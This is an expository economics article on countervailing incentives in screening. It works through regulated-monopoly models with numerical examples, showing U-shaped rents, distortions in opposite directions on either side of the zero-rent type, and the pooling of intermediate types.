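# Countervailing incentives in screening: U-shaped rents and the exclusion of intermediate types

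## Screening when every type wants to lie in the same direction

A screening problem arises when one party to a deal (the principal) sets the terms and the other (the agent) knows something relevant that the principal cannot see. For example, a defence ministry buys from a contractor without knowing its costs, and an insurer covers drivers without knowing how well each one drives. Economists call the agent's private information its type. The principal usually offers a menu of contracts designed so that different types choose different ones.

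Most of the theory of such menus deals with cases where every type gains by misrepresenting itself in the same direction. A contractor, for instance, gains by overstating its costs. Countervailing incentives appear when some types gain by overstating their type and others by understating it. The one-way case comes first here because the odd features of the two-way case are departures from it.

### The regulated firm

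Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied a regulator who must set prices and subsidies for a monopolist without knowing its costs. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, give a simpler version that is enough here. A principal buys a quantity q from a firm and values it at S(q), where each extra unit is worth something, but less than the one before. The firm's type is its constant marginal cost, θ. The firm may also have a fixed cost F, which is the same for all types and known to everyone, and which can stay at zero for now. If the principal pays t, the principal keeps S(q) − t and the firm keeps its rent, U = t − θq.

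The principal knows only that θ lies between a lowest cost θ₀ and a highest cost θ₁, with distribution G and density g. The firm knows θ. The principal makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, a court enforces whatever the firm accepts, and a firm that refuses gets zero.

A principal who knew θ would buy until the last unit was worth what it cost, S′(q) = θ, and pay exactly θq. This is the first best. Suppose S(q) = 3q − q²/2 and θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then S′(q) = 3 − q, so the first-best quantity is 3 − θ.

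Now suppose the principal offers those same contracts without knowing θ and asks the firm which one is meant for it. A firm with cost θ that claims a cost of θ′ gets paid θ′ per unit, spends θ per unit, and produces 3 − θ′ units, so its profit is (θ′ − θ)(3 − θ′). An honest claim earns zero profit, and profit rises with the claim up to θ′ = 1, so every firm claims the highest possible cost. Baron (1991), in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms*, makes the same point about marginal-cost pricing in telephone regulation, where the profit-maximising claim always lies above the true cost.

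Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out the mirror case, in which a monopolist sells goods of varying quality to buyers whose taste for quality, θ, is private information. Buyers with a high θ want to pass for buyers with a lower one, so rent rises with θ and the seller prices out the buyers with the lowest θ first.

### Why truthful menus are enough

The principal cannot do better than a menu by using a more complicated procedure, such as several rounds of bargaining or a long questionnaire. This follows from the revelation principle.

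Under any arrangement, each type of firm has a best way of behaving, which gives it some quantity and payment. The principal could instead ask the firm to state its type and give it the quantity and payment that this type would have ended up with. If a firm of type θ could gain by stating θ′, it could also have gained in the original arrangement by behaving as θ′ does, so its original behaviour would not have been its best. Telling the truth is therefore a best response, and the outcome is the same as before. The principal can thus consider only truthful menus, with one contract per type, without ruling out any achievable outcome.

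The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the revelation principle to Gibbard in 1973 and credits Myerson with its most general form and with pioneering its use in regulation and auctions. According to Laffont and Martimort, the name first appeared in Baron and Myerson's paper.

In practice, the agent doesn't have to state a type. Caillaud (2017), in *Principal - Agent model under screening*, pairs the revelation principle with a converse, the taxation principle, under which any truthful menu is equivalent to a price schedule that sets a payment for each quantity and lets the agent choose. "Reporting θ" is shorthand for choosing the item meant for θ.

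### What truth-telling costs

A menu now consists of a quantity q(θ) and a payment t(θ) for each type. The participation constraints require that every type the principal wants to serve get at least its reservation utility, here U(θ) ≥ 0. The incentive compatibility constraints require each type to do at least as well with its own contract as with any other type's.

Compare two types, θ and a costlier θ′. If the cheaper firm takes the contract of the costlier one, it collects the rent that contract gives θ′ and also saves θ′ − θ on every unit. If the costlier firm takes the cheaper one's contract, it loses the same amount per unit. Neither deviation pays only if

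(θ′ − θ) q(θ′) ≤ U(θ) − U(θ′) ≤ (θ′ − θ) q(θ).

Two things follow from this line. Reading its two ends together gives q(θ′) ≤ q(θ), so the quantity can never rise with cost. This holds whatever the principal's preferences are. And if we divide by θ′ − θ and let the two types draw together, the middle term turns into a slope:

U′(θ) = −q(θ).

This is the envelope condition. A firm whose unit cost is a cent lower earns a cent more rent on each unit it produces, because it could have reported the higher cost and kept the difference.

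Conversely, if U′ = −q everywhere and q never rises, then no type gains from any lie, large or small. A type θ that poses as a costlier θ′ gets U(θ′) + (θ′ − θ)q(θ′). If it tells the truth, it gets U(θ′) plus the integral of q(s) from θ to θ′, which is at least as much because q(s) ≥ q(θ′) over that range. Lies in the other direction fail for the same reason.

This works because of single-crossing, also known as the Spence–Mirrlees property. On a graph of payment against quantity, the contracts that leave a firm equally well off form a straight line of slope θ, because the firm must be paid θ for each extra unit. Lines of different slope cross at most once, so if a low-cost and a high-cost firm disagree about whether a larger order is worth its larger payment, the low-cost firm is always the one that wants the larger order. The principal can therefore check each type against its immediate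 neighbours and ignore the rest.

### The chain from the envelope condition to exclusion

Since q is never negative, U′ = −q says that rent falls steadily as cost rises, for as long as the firm produces anything. So if the highest-cost type gets at least zero, everyone else does too. An infinite list of participation constraints shrinks to one, U(θ₁) ≥ 0. The principal has no reason to leave that type anything, because cutting every payment by the same small amount disturbs nobody's choice and saves money. Hence U(θ₁) = 0, and every other type's rent is the sum of the quantities that the principal asks of the types costlier than it:

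U(θ) = ∫ q(s) ds, with s running from θ to θ₁.

The principal may also prefer to exclude some types by not trading with them. If a firm with cost θ′ accepts a contract, any firm with a lower cost could earn more from the same contract, so it would not stay out. Exclusion can therefore only start with the highest-cost firms.

For a general cost function C(q, θ), single-crossing means that marginal cost rises with θ. Rent falls with θ if total cost rises with θ, because the envelope condition is U′ = −∂C/∂θ. Caillaud states these two conditions as separate assumptions, but when cost is simply θq, they always hold together.

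### The optimal menu

The principal wants to maximise the expected value of S(q) − t. Since t = U + θq, that is the expected surplus S(q) − θq minus the expected rent. The rent formula turns the second part into something that depends on quantities alone. Each unit asked of type θ adds to the rent of every type cheaper than θ, and there are G(θ) of those. Adding up over types (formally, integrating by parts), the principal's problem is to choose q(θ) to maximise

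∫ [ S(q(θ)) − (θ + G(θ)/g(θ)) q(θ) ] g(θ) dθ.

The bracket is the virtual surplus: what trade with type θ creates, minus the rent that this trade forces the principal to leave to other types. Maximising it type by type gives

S′(q) = θ + G(θ)/g(θ).

The principal chooses quantities as if each firm's marginal cost were higher than it is by G(θ)/g(θ). Suppose the principal asks for one more unit from the firms in a thin slice of types around θ. There are g(θ) such firms per unit of width, and the principal gains S′(q) − θ on each. But all G(θ) firms with lower costs can now pose as a firm in that slice on slightly better terms, so each must be paid a correspondingly higher rent. At the optimum, the gain (S′(q) − θ)g(θ) equals the added rent G(θ), so S′(q) = θ + G(θ)/g(θ). G is zero for the lowest-cost type, so that type produces its first-best quantity, and every other type produces less than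 its own.

In the running example G(θ) = θ and g = 1, so the condition is 3 − q = 2θ and the optimal quantity is 3 − 2θ, compared with a first best of 3 − θ. The rent is (1 − θ)(2 − θ) and the payment is 2 − θ².

| Marginal cost θ | First-best quantity | Optimal quantity | Payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
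| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.44 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The highest-cost firm produces half of its first-best quantity, even though its last unit is worth 2 and costs 1 to make, because a larger order for that firm would raise the rents needed to keep all the lower-cost firms truthful. With first-best quantities, average surplus would be 19/6 (about 3.17) and the firms would keep 7/6 in rent, leaving the principal 2. The optimal menu lowers average surplus by 1/6, to 3, but lowers average rent by 1/3, to 5/6, so the principal keeps 13/6 (about 2.17).

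Laffont and Martimort explain why a principal who cares only about her own payoff always gains from some distortion. At the first best, the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, so a small cut in quantity loses almost no surplus, while the rent it saves is proportional to the cut. The principal keeps cutting until the surplus lost from a further small cut equals the rent saved. A principal who also values the firm's profit stops sooner. If each unit of profit has a weight α between 0 and 1, the distortion term in the formula is multiplied by 1 − α, so the distortion disappears at α = 1.

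The formula applies only if the quantity it gives never rises with θ. This holds as long as θ + G/g never falls, which is true for most familiar distributions. Where θ + G/g falls, the principal has to give a range of types the same quantity and payment. This pooling comes only from the shape of the principal's beliefs here.

In the example, the virtual surplus at the best quantity is (3 − 2θ)²/2. This is still 1/2 at θ = 1, so without a fixed cost the principal serves every firm. With a fixed cost of F = 1, every firm is still worth serving in the first best, because even the costliest creates a surplus of 2 before the fixed cost. But the virtual surplus falls below 1 once θ exceeds about 0.79, so the principal excludes roughly the most expensive fifth of firms. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find that excluding the higher-cost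 types can also be optimal for a regulator who can neither pay the firm nor tax it.

### What the result rests on

Part of the firm's advantage comes from timing. If a risk-neutral firm signed before learning its cost, it would only need to break even on average. The principal could then sell it the whole project for a fee of 19/6 and let it keep S(q), and the firm would choose the first-best quantity. A firm whose cost turned out to be high would lose money. Rents exist in the standard model because each type knows its cost when it sees the offer and can refuse.

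The principal must also stick to the menu. Once a firm has picked the smallest order, the principal knows that the firm's cost is 1 and that both sides would gain from a bigger order. If firms expect the principal to renegotiate, the low-cost firms will pick the smallest order too. Baron considers this a serious practical problem for regulators, since a commission cannot easily bind its successors.

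The rent has its one-way shape because the model assumes that no type has a better alternative than another. We could conclude that every firm accepts if the costliest one does because each firm compared its rent with the same zero. If every firm could instead earn 1 elsewhere, all payments would rise by 1 and the principal might exclude more of the expensive firms, as with a fixed cost, but the order of the types would stay the same. Laffont and Martimort call the assumption of a common outside option "debatable" in a footnote, Caillaud lists it as an "important simplification", and Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, remarks that it is "rarely true in reality". A firm that can produce cheaply for the principal can probably produce cheaply for somebody else, in which case its reservation utility depends on its type.

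## How a better outside option turns the incentive to lie around: two types

Evans (2010), in *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility*, argues that a supplier's reservation utility can depend on its costs. For example, a company that supplies medicines to a public drug scheme could sell them to private patients instead, and a defence contractor could sell its weapons abroad. A low-cost producer gives up more profit elsewhere when it signs with the government, so the government has to pay it more to sign. A high-cost producer gives up less, so it would like to pass for a low-cost one. Martimort and Stole note that outside options may also differ by type because of rival principals and ownership of productive assets.

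Laffont and Martimort study the effect in the smallest model that can show it, with two cost types. Only the efficient type has an outside option, worth U₀. As U₀ rises, the optimal contract passes through five regimes, from the standard contract of the last section to one with the opposite distortion.

### The set-up

Suppose the principal values q units at S(q) = 10q − q²/2, so that S′(q) = 10 − q. The firm's marginal cost is either 1 (the efficient firm) or 2 (the inefficient firm), with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The first-best outputs are 9 for the efficient firm and 8 for the inefficient one. The inefficient firm gets zero if it refuses the contract, and the efficient firm gets U₀.

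In the last section a firm's profit, t − θq, was also its rent, because every firm would have earned zero elsewhere. Now the efficient firm can earn U₀ elsewhere, so its rent is only the part of its profit above U₀. Let q₁ and π₁ be the efficient firm's output and profit, and q₂ and π₂ the inefficient firm's.

With a cost difference of 1, the truth-telling condition from the last section becomes

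q₂ ≤ π₁ − π₂ ≤ q₁.

The left-hand inequality is the efficient firm's incentive constraint, and the right-hand one is the inefficient firm's. The participation constraints are π₁ ≥ U₀ and π₂ ≥ 0.

A principal who knew the firm's cost would ask the efficient firm for 9 units and leave it a profit of U₀, and ask the inefficient firm for 8 units and leave it a profit of 0. If the principal did not know the cost, this menu would induce truthful reports only if U₀, the gap between the two profits, were between 8 and 9. If U₀ is 5, the efficient firm earns 5 by telling the truth and 8 by claiming to be inefficient. If U₀ is 12, the efficient firm prefers to tell the truth, but the inefficient firm can earn 12 − 9 = 3 by claiming to be efficient.

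### The five regimes

Screening problems are usually solved by guessing which constraints bind (hold with equality at the optimum), dropping the others, and checking afterwards that the solution satisfies the dropped ones. With a type-dependent outside option, which constraints bind depends on U₀.

As long as U₀ is below 7, the outside option has no effect on the contract. The principal cuts the inefficient firm's output below 8 because each unit cut lowers the efficient firm's profit by 1. With equally likely types, the principal stops where the last unit is worth 1 more than it costs to produce, so S′(q₂) = 3 and q₂ = 7. The efficient firm produces 9 and earns a profit of 7, which gives it a rent of 7 − U₀ over its outside option. The binding constraints are the inefficient firm's participation constraint and the efficient firm's incentive constraint.

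When U₀ is between 7 and 8, a profit of 7 is too little to attract the efficient firm, so the principal must leave it U₀ whatever else the menu contains. Holding the inefficient firm's output, q₂, down to 7 now saves nothing, since its only purpose was to limit the efficient firm's profit. The principal therefore raises q₂ to U₀, where the efficient firm would earn exactly U₀ by lying. Both participation constraints and the efficient firm's incentive constraint bind, and neither firm earns any rent. The distortion shrinks as U₀ rises and disappears at U₀ = 8.

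When the efficient firm's outside option is worth between 8 and 9, both outputs are first best. The principal has no reason to raise the inefficient firm's output above 8, so as the outside option improves, it increases only the efficient firm's payment. Only the two participation constraints bind, and the principal does as well as if it knew the firm's cost. Caillaud finds the same undistorted range in the mirror case, where a seller faces two types of buyer and the type that values the good more has the better outside option.

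When U₀ is just above 9, the inefficient firm would gain by claiming to be efficient. The principal prevents this by raising the efficient firm's output to q₁ = U₀, which keeps the profit from the lie at zero. Both participation constraints still bind, so neither firm earns rent, and the inefficient firm's incentive constraint now binds too.

When U₀ exceeds 10, raising the efficient firm's output above 10 would cost the principal more than it saves, so output stays at 10. The inefficient firm can then earn U₀ − 10 by claiming to be efficient, and the principal has to pay it that much rent to tell the truth. Its participation constraint is therefore slack, while its incentive constraint and the efficient firm's participation constraint bind. Only the inefficient firm, which has no outside option, now earns a rent.

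The table gives one example from each regime. The last two columns compare the principal's expected payoff with what it would be if the principal knew the firm's cost.

| U₀ | Output, efficient | Output, inefficient | Rent, efficient | Rent, inefficient | Principal's payoff | Payoff if cost were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 32.5 | 33.75 |
| 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 32.44 | 32.5 |
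| 8.5 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 31.44 | 31.5 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 30.25 |

A better outside option for the agent never helps the principal, but it can reduce the loss from private information. The principal loses 3.75 by not knowing the firm's cost when U₀ = 0, and 1.25 when U₀ = 5. The loss is zero when U₀ is between 8 and 9, then grows again. When U₀ is below 7, a small increase costs the principal nothing, because the efficient firm already earns more than U₀. Between 8 and 9, each extra unit of U₀ costs the principal half a unit on average, since the principal pays it only when the firm is efficient. Above 10, each extra unit costs a full unit, because the principal must raise the inefficient firm's payment by the same amount as the efficient firm's.

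All four thresholds equal outputs here only because the two marginal costs differ by 1. In general, each threshold is the corresponding output multiplied by the cost difference.

### Why the last distortion is upward

In the standard model, the principal asks the inefficient firm to produce too little. When the inefficient firm is the one that wants to lie, the principal instead asks the efficient firm to produce too much.

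Suppose U₀ = 12 and the principal starts with first-best outputs. The efficient firm makes 9 units at a cost of 9 and needs a profit of 12, so its payment is 21. An inefficient firm that took this contract would spend 18 and earn 3, so the principal must leave it a rent of 3 to make it choose its own contract. If the principal asks the efficient firm for a tenth unit and pays it 1 more, the efficient firm is equally well off. But the tenth unit would cost the inefficient firm 2, so it would earn only 22 − 20 = 2 by lying, and the principal can cut its rent by 1.

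The tenth unit is worth 0.5 to the principal and costs 1 to make, so the principal loses 0.5 on it when the firm is efficient. But asking for it saves the principal 1 when the firm is inefficient. The two cases are equally likely, so the principal gains on average. An eleventh unit would lose 1.5 and save 1, so the principal stops at ten. Asking the efficient firm for less would make matters worse, because the inefficient firm would most like a contract with a large payment and little work.

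In Laffont and Martimort's general formula, the efficient firm's output satisfies

S′(q₁) = θ − Δθ(1 − ν)/ν,

where θ is the efficient firm's marginal cost, Δθ is the difference between the two marginal costs and ν is the probability that the firm is efficient. The rarer the efficient firm, the larger the distortion, because the principal bears the cost of the extra output less often and saves the rent more often. In the example the right-hand side is zero, so the principal buys up to the point where one more unit is worth nothing to it. If only a quarter of firms were efficient, the formula would give an output of 12 (for a sufficiently high U₀). The principal would then take two units that it would rather not have, just to make the contract harder to imitate.

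The distortion can also affect a variable other than output. In Evans's procurement model, the government reimburses a project's observed cost, and the firm can lower that cost through effort the government cannot see. If reservation utility falls with cost, a high-cost firm gains by understating its cost and collecting the higher fee meant for a low-cost firm. The government responds by demanding more effort, which makes understating more burdensome.

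Textbooks often summarise the standard result as "no distortion at the top", where the top is the most efficient firm or the keenest buyer. Caillaud points out that the label doesn't settle which type is at the top. The undistorted type, which is also the one that can earn a rent, is whichever type would prefer the other's contract if the principal offered its full-information menu. In the example, that is the efficient firm when U₀ is below 8 and the inefficient firm when U₀ is above 9.

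### Fixed costs in place of outside options

The incentive to lie can also turn around when no firm has an outside option. In *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, which gave the subject its name, Lewis and Sappington (1989) assume that firms with higher marginal costs have lower fixed costs. For example, one plant might have expensive machinery and low running costs, while another has little machinery and high running costs.

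Suppose the efficient firm must spend 15 before it can produce anything, and the inefficient firm only 3. Each firm avoids this expense if it refuses the contract. The efficient firm therefore accepts only if t − q is at least 15, and the inefficient firm only if t − 2q is at least 3. The truth-telling conditions don't change, because a firm pays its own fixed cost whichever contract it picks. If we subtract 3 from every payment, these minimums fall to 12 for the efficient firm and 0 for the inefficient firm, which is the earlier problem with U₀ = 12. Laffont and Martimort show that, in general, the difference between the two fixed costs takes the place of U₀.

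The solution is therefore the same as with the outside option, except that both payments are 3 higher. The efficient firm produces 10 and is paid 25, and the inefficient firm produces 8 and is paid 21. After all its costs, the efficient firm has 25 − 10 − 15 = 0 left, and the inefficient firm has 21 − 16 − 3 = 2. The inefficient firm gets this rent because it could have claimed to own the expensive machinery and asked the principal to pay for it.

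Only the difference between the fixed costs matters. A fixed cost common to both firms would not change the incentive to lie, as in the last section. If the inefficient firm had the higher fixed cost, the efficient firm would be easier to attract, and the standard contract would still hold. A second incentive arises only if the fixed cost falls enough as marginal cost rises. In this example, a gap of 6 would be too small to change the outputs.

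Type-dependent reservation utility appeared before Lewis and Sappington's paper. The first early example Laffont and Martimort list is Moore (1985), *Optimal Labour Contracts when Workers have a Variety of Privately Observed Reservation Wages*. In Moore's model, a firm does not know what each of its contracted workers could earn elsewhere, and it screens them using hours, wages and redundancy payments. The workers' private information is the outside option itself, whereas in the two-type model the outside option depends on the agent's privately known cost.

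The direction of the distortion in Moore's paper depends on the workers' preferences. In one polar case, which corresponds to permanent layoffs, the firm keeps too many workers, and those it keeps are worse off than those it randomly dismisses. Moore calls this "involuntary retention". In the other, which corresponds to temporary layoffs, the firm employs too few workers, and those it lays off are worse off than those it keeps. Moore also proved several of the results with all the truth-telling constraints included, without guessing in advance which would bind.

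### What needs more than two types

So far the principal has always served both firms, but it will exclude the efficient one if U₀ is high enough. When U₀ is above 10, keeping the efficient firm means leaving it U₀ and leaving the inefficient firm U₀ − 10, which gives the principal an expected payoff of 41 − U₀. If the principal excludes the efficient firm, it can order 8 units from the inefficient firm for a payment of 16 and leave it no rent, for an expected payoff of 16. The principal therefore excludes the efficient firm once U₀ exceeds 25, although a principal who knew the firm's cost would hire it until U₀ reached 40.5.

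If all firms had the same outside option, exclusion could only start with the highest-cost firms. Here the efficient firm stays out, because it would earn 8 from the contract meant for the inefficient firm and gets more than 25 elsewhere. Exclusion also differs from a contract for zero output, which the efficient firm would accept only if the principal paid it U₀.

Still, whichever firm the principal excludes, it is at one end of the range of types, since two types have no middle.

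Pooling does not occur either, because in every regime the efficient firm produces at least 9 and the inefficient firm at most 8. The two firms therefore cannot both be indifferent between the contracts, since both truth-telling conditions would then hold with equality, giving q₂ = π₁ − π₂ = q₁. At most one kind of lie is a threat at a given U₀, and the principal deters it by moving the two outputs further apart.

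With three types, the middle type's contract can attract both the low-cost and the high-cost type. The low-cost type would take it by overstating its cost, and the principal can discourage that by asking the middle type for less output. The high-cost type would take it by understating its cost, and the principal can discourage that only by asking the middle type for more. *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) shows that, with a continuum of types, this conflict can lead the principal to ask for the same output from an interval of intermediate types.

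## Why the rent is U-shaped: Lewis and Sappington's regulated firm

The two-type model cannot show what happens when types on both sides of a given type would lie to get its contract. Lewis and Sappington studied a regulated firm with a range of possible types. In their model, the types at the two ends of the range earn the highest rents, a type in between earns no rent, and many of the types around it get the same contract.

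### The firm and its two costs

The firm has a constant marginal cost θ and a fixed cost F(θ), so q units cost it θq + F(θ). F falls as θ rises, as it would if firms that spent more on their plant could run it more cheaply. The principal knows the function F but observes neither cost. Either cost determines the other, so the firm's private information is a single number.

F is also concave, which here means that the fixed cost falls faster and faster as θ rises.

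We can add such a fixed cost to the running example from the standard model, where S(q) = 3q − q²/2 and θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Let

F(θ) = 3 − 2θ − θ²/2.

The firm with a marginal cost of 0 then spends 3 on its plant, and the firm with a marginal cost of 1 spends only 0.5. A firm that refuses the contract spends nothing and earns nothing. The first-best output is still 3 − θ, because the fixed cost doesn't affect the value or cost of the last unit. First-best surplus after all costs is 1.5 − θ + θ², which is at least 1.25, so a principal who knew θ would hire every firm.

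### Why the two ends lie in opposite directions

Suppose the principal offers the first-best menu without knowing θ. A firm that reports a marginal cost of θ′ makes 3 − θ′ units and receives θ′(3 − θ′) + F(θ′), which exactly covers the total cost of a firm whose marginal cost really is θ′.

Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, point out that a firm that exaggerates its marginal cost in this setting also understates its fixed cost. If the firm with θ = 0 claims 0.1, it gets an order for 2.9 units and 0.29 towards running costs that it doesn't have. The payment for its plant is 0.205 too low, so it gains 0.085 by lying.

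The firm with θ = 1 also earns 0.085 by claiming 0.9. The regulator then orders 2.1 units, paying 0.21 too little for running costs and 0.295 too much for the plant. The firm with θ = 1/2 loses 0.015 whether it claims 0.4 or 0.6.

A firm with cost θ does best by claiming (1 + θ)/3. All the claims therefore fall between 1/3 and 2/3, and only the firm at 1/2 tells the truth. Without the fixed cost, every firm claimed the highest possible θ.

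Whether a firm overstates or understates depends on the size of its order. A firm that raises its claim slightly collects a little more on each of its q units and loses a little of the payment for its plant, at the rate −F′(θ) at which the fixed cost falls. The gain and the loss cancel when

q = −F′(θ).

This reservation quantity is 2 + θ in the example. A firm told to produce more than this gains by overstating θ, and a firm told to produce less gains by understating it. The first-best output, 3 − θ, is larger than 2 + θ when θ is below 1/2 and smaller when θ is above 1/2.

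Aguirre and Beitia use this crossing as a general test for countervailing incentives, which are present if and only if some type inside the range has a first-best quantity equal to its reservation quantity. If the fixed cost fell by only 1 for each unit of θ, the reservation quantity would be 1. Every first-best quantity is larger than that, so every firm would overstate θ, as in the standard model. If the fixed cost fell by 4 instead, every firm would understate θ. When F is concave, the two quantities can cross only once, because the reservation quantity rises with θ while the first-best quantity falls.

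### The shape of the rent

The firm's rent is now U(θ) = t − θq − F(θ). As in the two-type model, the fixed cost drops out of the truth-telling conditions, so t − θq must have slope −q(θ), and q must never rise with θ. Subtracting the fixed cost gives

U′(θ) = −q(θ) − F′(θ).

A firm with a slightly higher marginal cost earns slightly less on each unit, as before, but its plant costs slightly less. In the example, U′ = 2 + θ − q, so rent falls with θ when output is above the reservation quantity, 2 + θ, and rises when output is below it.

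Truth-telling requires that output not rise with θ, so −q(θ) never falls as θ rises. F is concave, so −F′(θ) rises. The slope of the rent therefore rises with θ, which makes U convex. This is true of every menu that induces truth-telling, not only the optimal one.

The convexity of rent can also be shown without calculus. Before the fixed cost, each contract on the menu gives the firm t − θq, which is a straight line when plotted against θ. The firm picks the best contract for its own θ, so its earnings before the fixed cost follow the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, which is always convex. The fixed cost is concave in θ, so subtracting it leaves a convex function. The argument works even if output jumps from one type to the next.

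If the firm with the lowest θ must produce more than its reservation quantity and the firm with the highest θ must produce less than its own, the rent U first falls and then rises as θ increases. The worst-off type therefore lies between them.

Convexity also means that only one type can earn zero rent. To hold an interval of firms at zero rent, the principal would have to give each of them its reservation quantity, 2 + θ. That quantity rises with θ, so the firms would misreport θ.

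### What still holds and what fails

Single-crossing still holds because each extra unit costs the firm θ, however much it spent on its plant. The rule that output may not rise with θ depends only on single-crossing.

Rent no longer falls steadily with θ, because a firm with a higher marginal cost no longer has a higher total cost at every output. The firms with θ = 0 and θ = 1 can each make 2.5 units for 3. The first spends all of it on the plant, while the second spends 0.5 on the plant and 2.5 on running it. The firm with θ = 1/2 needs 3.125. Its marginal cost is the average of the other two firms', but its fixed cost is 1.875, above their average of 1.75. The middle firm therefore has the highest total cost for a middle-sized order, even though it has neither the highest fixed cost nor the highest marginal cost.

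Nöldeke and Samuelson (2004), in *Decomposable Principal-Agent Problems*, separate these two properties by assuming single-crossing throughout while letting rent rise or fall with type. They consider rent that changes direction a more fundamental obstacle to the standard method than ordinary pooling. In the standard model, the principal knows from the start that the highest-cost firm will earn zero rent. When rent can change direction, which type earns zero rent depends on the menu the principal is trying to find.

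### Too little output on one side, too much on the other

In the example we can guess the zero-rent type and check the guess at the end. Suppose it is θ = 1/2, where the first-best and reservation quantities meet. Then the rents on the two sides are

U(θ) = ∫ [q(s) − 2 − s] ds, with s running from θ to 1/2, for firms below 1/2, and

U(θ) = ∫ [2 + s − q(s)] ds, with s running from 1/2 to θ, for firms above 1/2.

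The quantity q(s) enters the two formulas with opposite signs. An extra unit for a firm below 1/2 raises the rent of every firm with a lower θ, exactly as in the standard model, so the principal cuts output below the first best. An extra unit for a firm above 1/2 lowers the rent of every firm with a higher θ, so here the principal raises output above the first best. The conditions are

S′(q) = θ + G(θ)/g(θ) for θ below 1/2,

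S′(q) = θ − (1 − G(θ))/g(θ) for θ above 1/2.

In the example they give outputs of 3 − 2θ and 4 − 2θ.

The increase makes the order less attractive to firms with a higher marginal cost, as the tenth unit does in the two-type model.

Armstrong and Sappington describe the same distortions in terms of prices, since a utility regulator usually sets a price and lets customers decide how much to buy. If S(q) is the value customers get from q units, they buy q units at a price of 3 − q. Underproduction then corresponds to a price above marginal cost, and overproduction to a price below it.

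The principal would do better with no distortion than by applying the standard formula to every firm, which distorts quantities in the wrong direction for half of them. If the principal asked every firm for 3 − 2θ units, the firm with θ = 1/3 would earn no rent and the firm with θ = 1 would earn a rent of 2/3. The principal's average payoff would be 1, compared with 1.25 under first-best quantities.

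### Why the principal pools the middle

The two formulas cannot both apply right up to θ = 1/2. Output would jump from about 2 to about 3 where the formula changes from 3 − 2θ to 4 − 2θ, but the firm reports its marginal cost truthfully only if output never rises with that cost.

For example, the firm with θ = 0.4 would make 2.2 units and the firm with θ = 0.6 would make 2.8. The principal would have to pay at least 0.36 for the extra 0.6 units, or the firm with θ = 0.6 would prefer the smaller order. But the firm with θ = 0.4 can make those units for 0.24, so it would take the larger order too.

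The principal would like firms just below the middle to make less than the first best and firms just above it to make more, but it cannot have both, so its best option is to give them all the same order. In the example, every firm with θ between 1/4 and 3/4 gets an order for 2.5 units at a payment of 3.125. The pool ends at those two values because 3 − 2θ falls to 2.5 at 1/4 and 4 − 2θ falls to 2.5 at 3/4.

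The optimal output is therefore 3 − 2θ up to 1/4, 2.5 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 4 − 2θ above 3/4.

| Marginal cost θ | Fixed cost | First-best output | Optimal output | Payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 2.469 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.219 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.688 | 0.188 |

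The rent is 3/16 at both ends and zero only at θ = 1/2. The firms at those three points produce their first-best quantities. Firms between 0 and 1/2 produce too little, and firms between 1/2 and 1 produce too much.

The right size for the pooled order is 2.5. Suppose the principal adds a little to it and raises the payment by half as much, which keeps the firm with θ = 1/2 at zero rent. The extra output is worth 0.5 per unit and costs the pooled firms 0.5 per unit on average, so surplus doesn't change. Firms with θ below 1/2 gain rent and firms above 1/2 lose the same amount in total, so the principal gains nothing by raising or lowering the order slightly.

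We still have to check the guess that the zero-rent type is 1/2. The firm at 1/2 receives its reservation quantity of 2.5 units, so the rent is flat there. Since U is convex, this is its lowest point, and every other firm earns more than zero. The menu is optimal when the principal has to satisfy only the participation constraint of the firm at 1/2. Since it also satisfies all the other participation constraints, no menu that satisfies them all can do better.

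This result depends on the symmetry of the example. If low-θ firms were more common than high-θ firms, a slightly smaller pooled order would save more rent at the low end than it added at the high end. The principal would therefore shrink the order, and the zero-rent type would move below 1/2. In their proposition for this case, Aguirre and Beitia always place the pool at the quantity where the first-best and reservation quantities meet. That is correct when the two ends balance, as they do here, but not for every distribution.

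The standard model also allowed pooling, but only if the principal's beliefs had an awkward shape. Here the beliefs are uniform, and the two opposite distortions cause the pooling. It depends on the curvature of F, since Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's *On Countervailing Incentives* (1995) found that the optimal contract separates all types if the agent's utility is quasiconcave in its type (has a single peak) and may pool them if it is quasiconvex (has a single trough).

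### What the second incentive is worth to the principal

Armstrong and Sappington note that a firm with private information about two costs need not be harder to regulate than a firm with private information about one. The two costs are related, so a firm that lies to gain on one gives up something on the other.

In the example, a principal who knew θ would earn 4/3 on average, or about 1.333. The optimal menu earns 61/48, or about 1.271, so private information costs the principal 1/16, compared with 1 in the standard example, which has no fixed cost. The average rent is about 0.05, compared with about 0.83 in the standard example.

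The pooled menu raises the principal's average payoff only slightly over first-best quantities, by 1/48. It lowers the average rent from 8/96 to 5/96 but also lowers average surplus by 1/96. The principal has little reason to distort firms' output when most of them would gain little from lying.

The principal earns 1.25 on each pooled firm and up to 1.3125 on the firms at the ends, so it has no reason to exclude anyone here. But the firms it earns least from are in the middle of the range, whereas in the standard model they are the ones with the highest marginal cost.

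### Lewis and Sappington's other work on regulation

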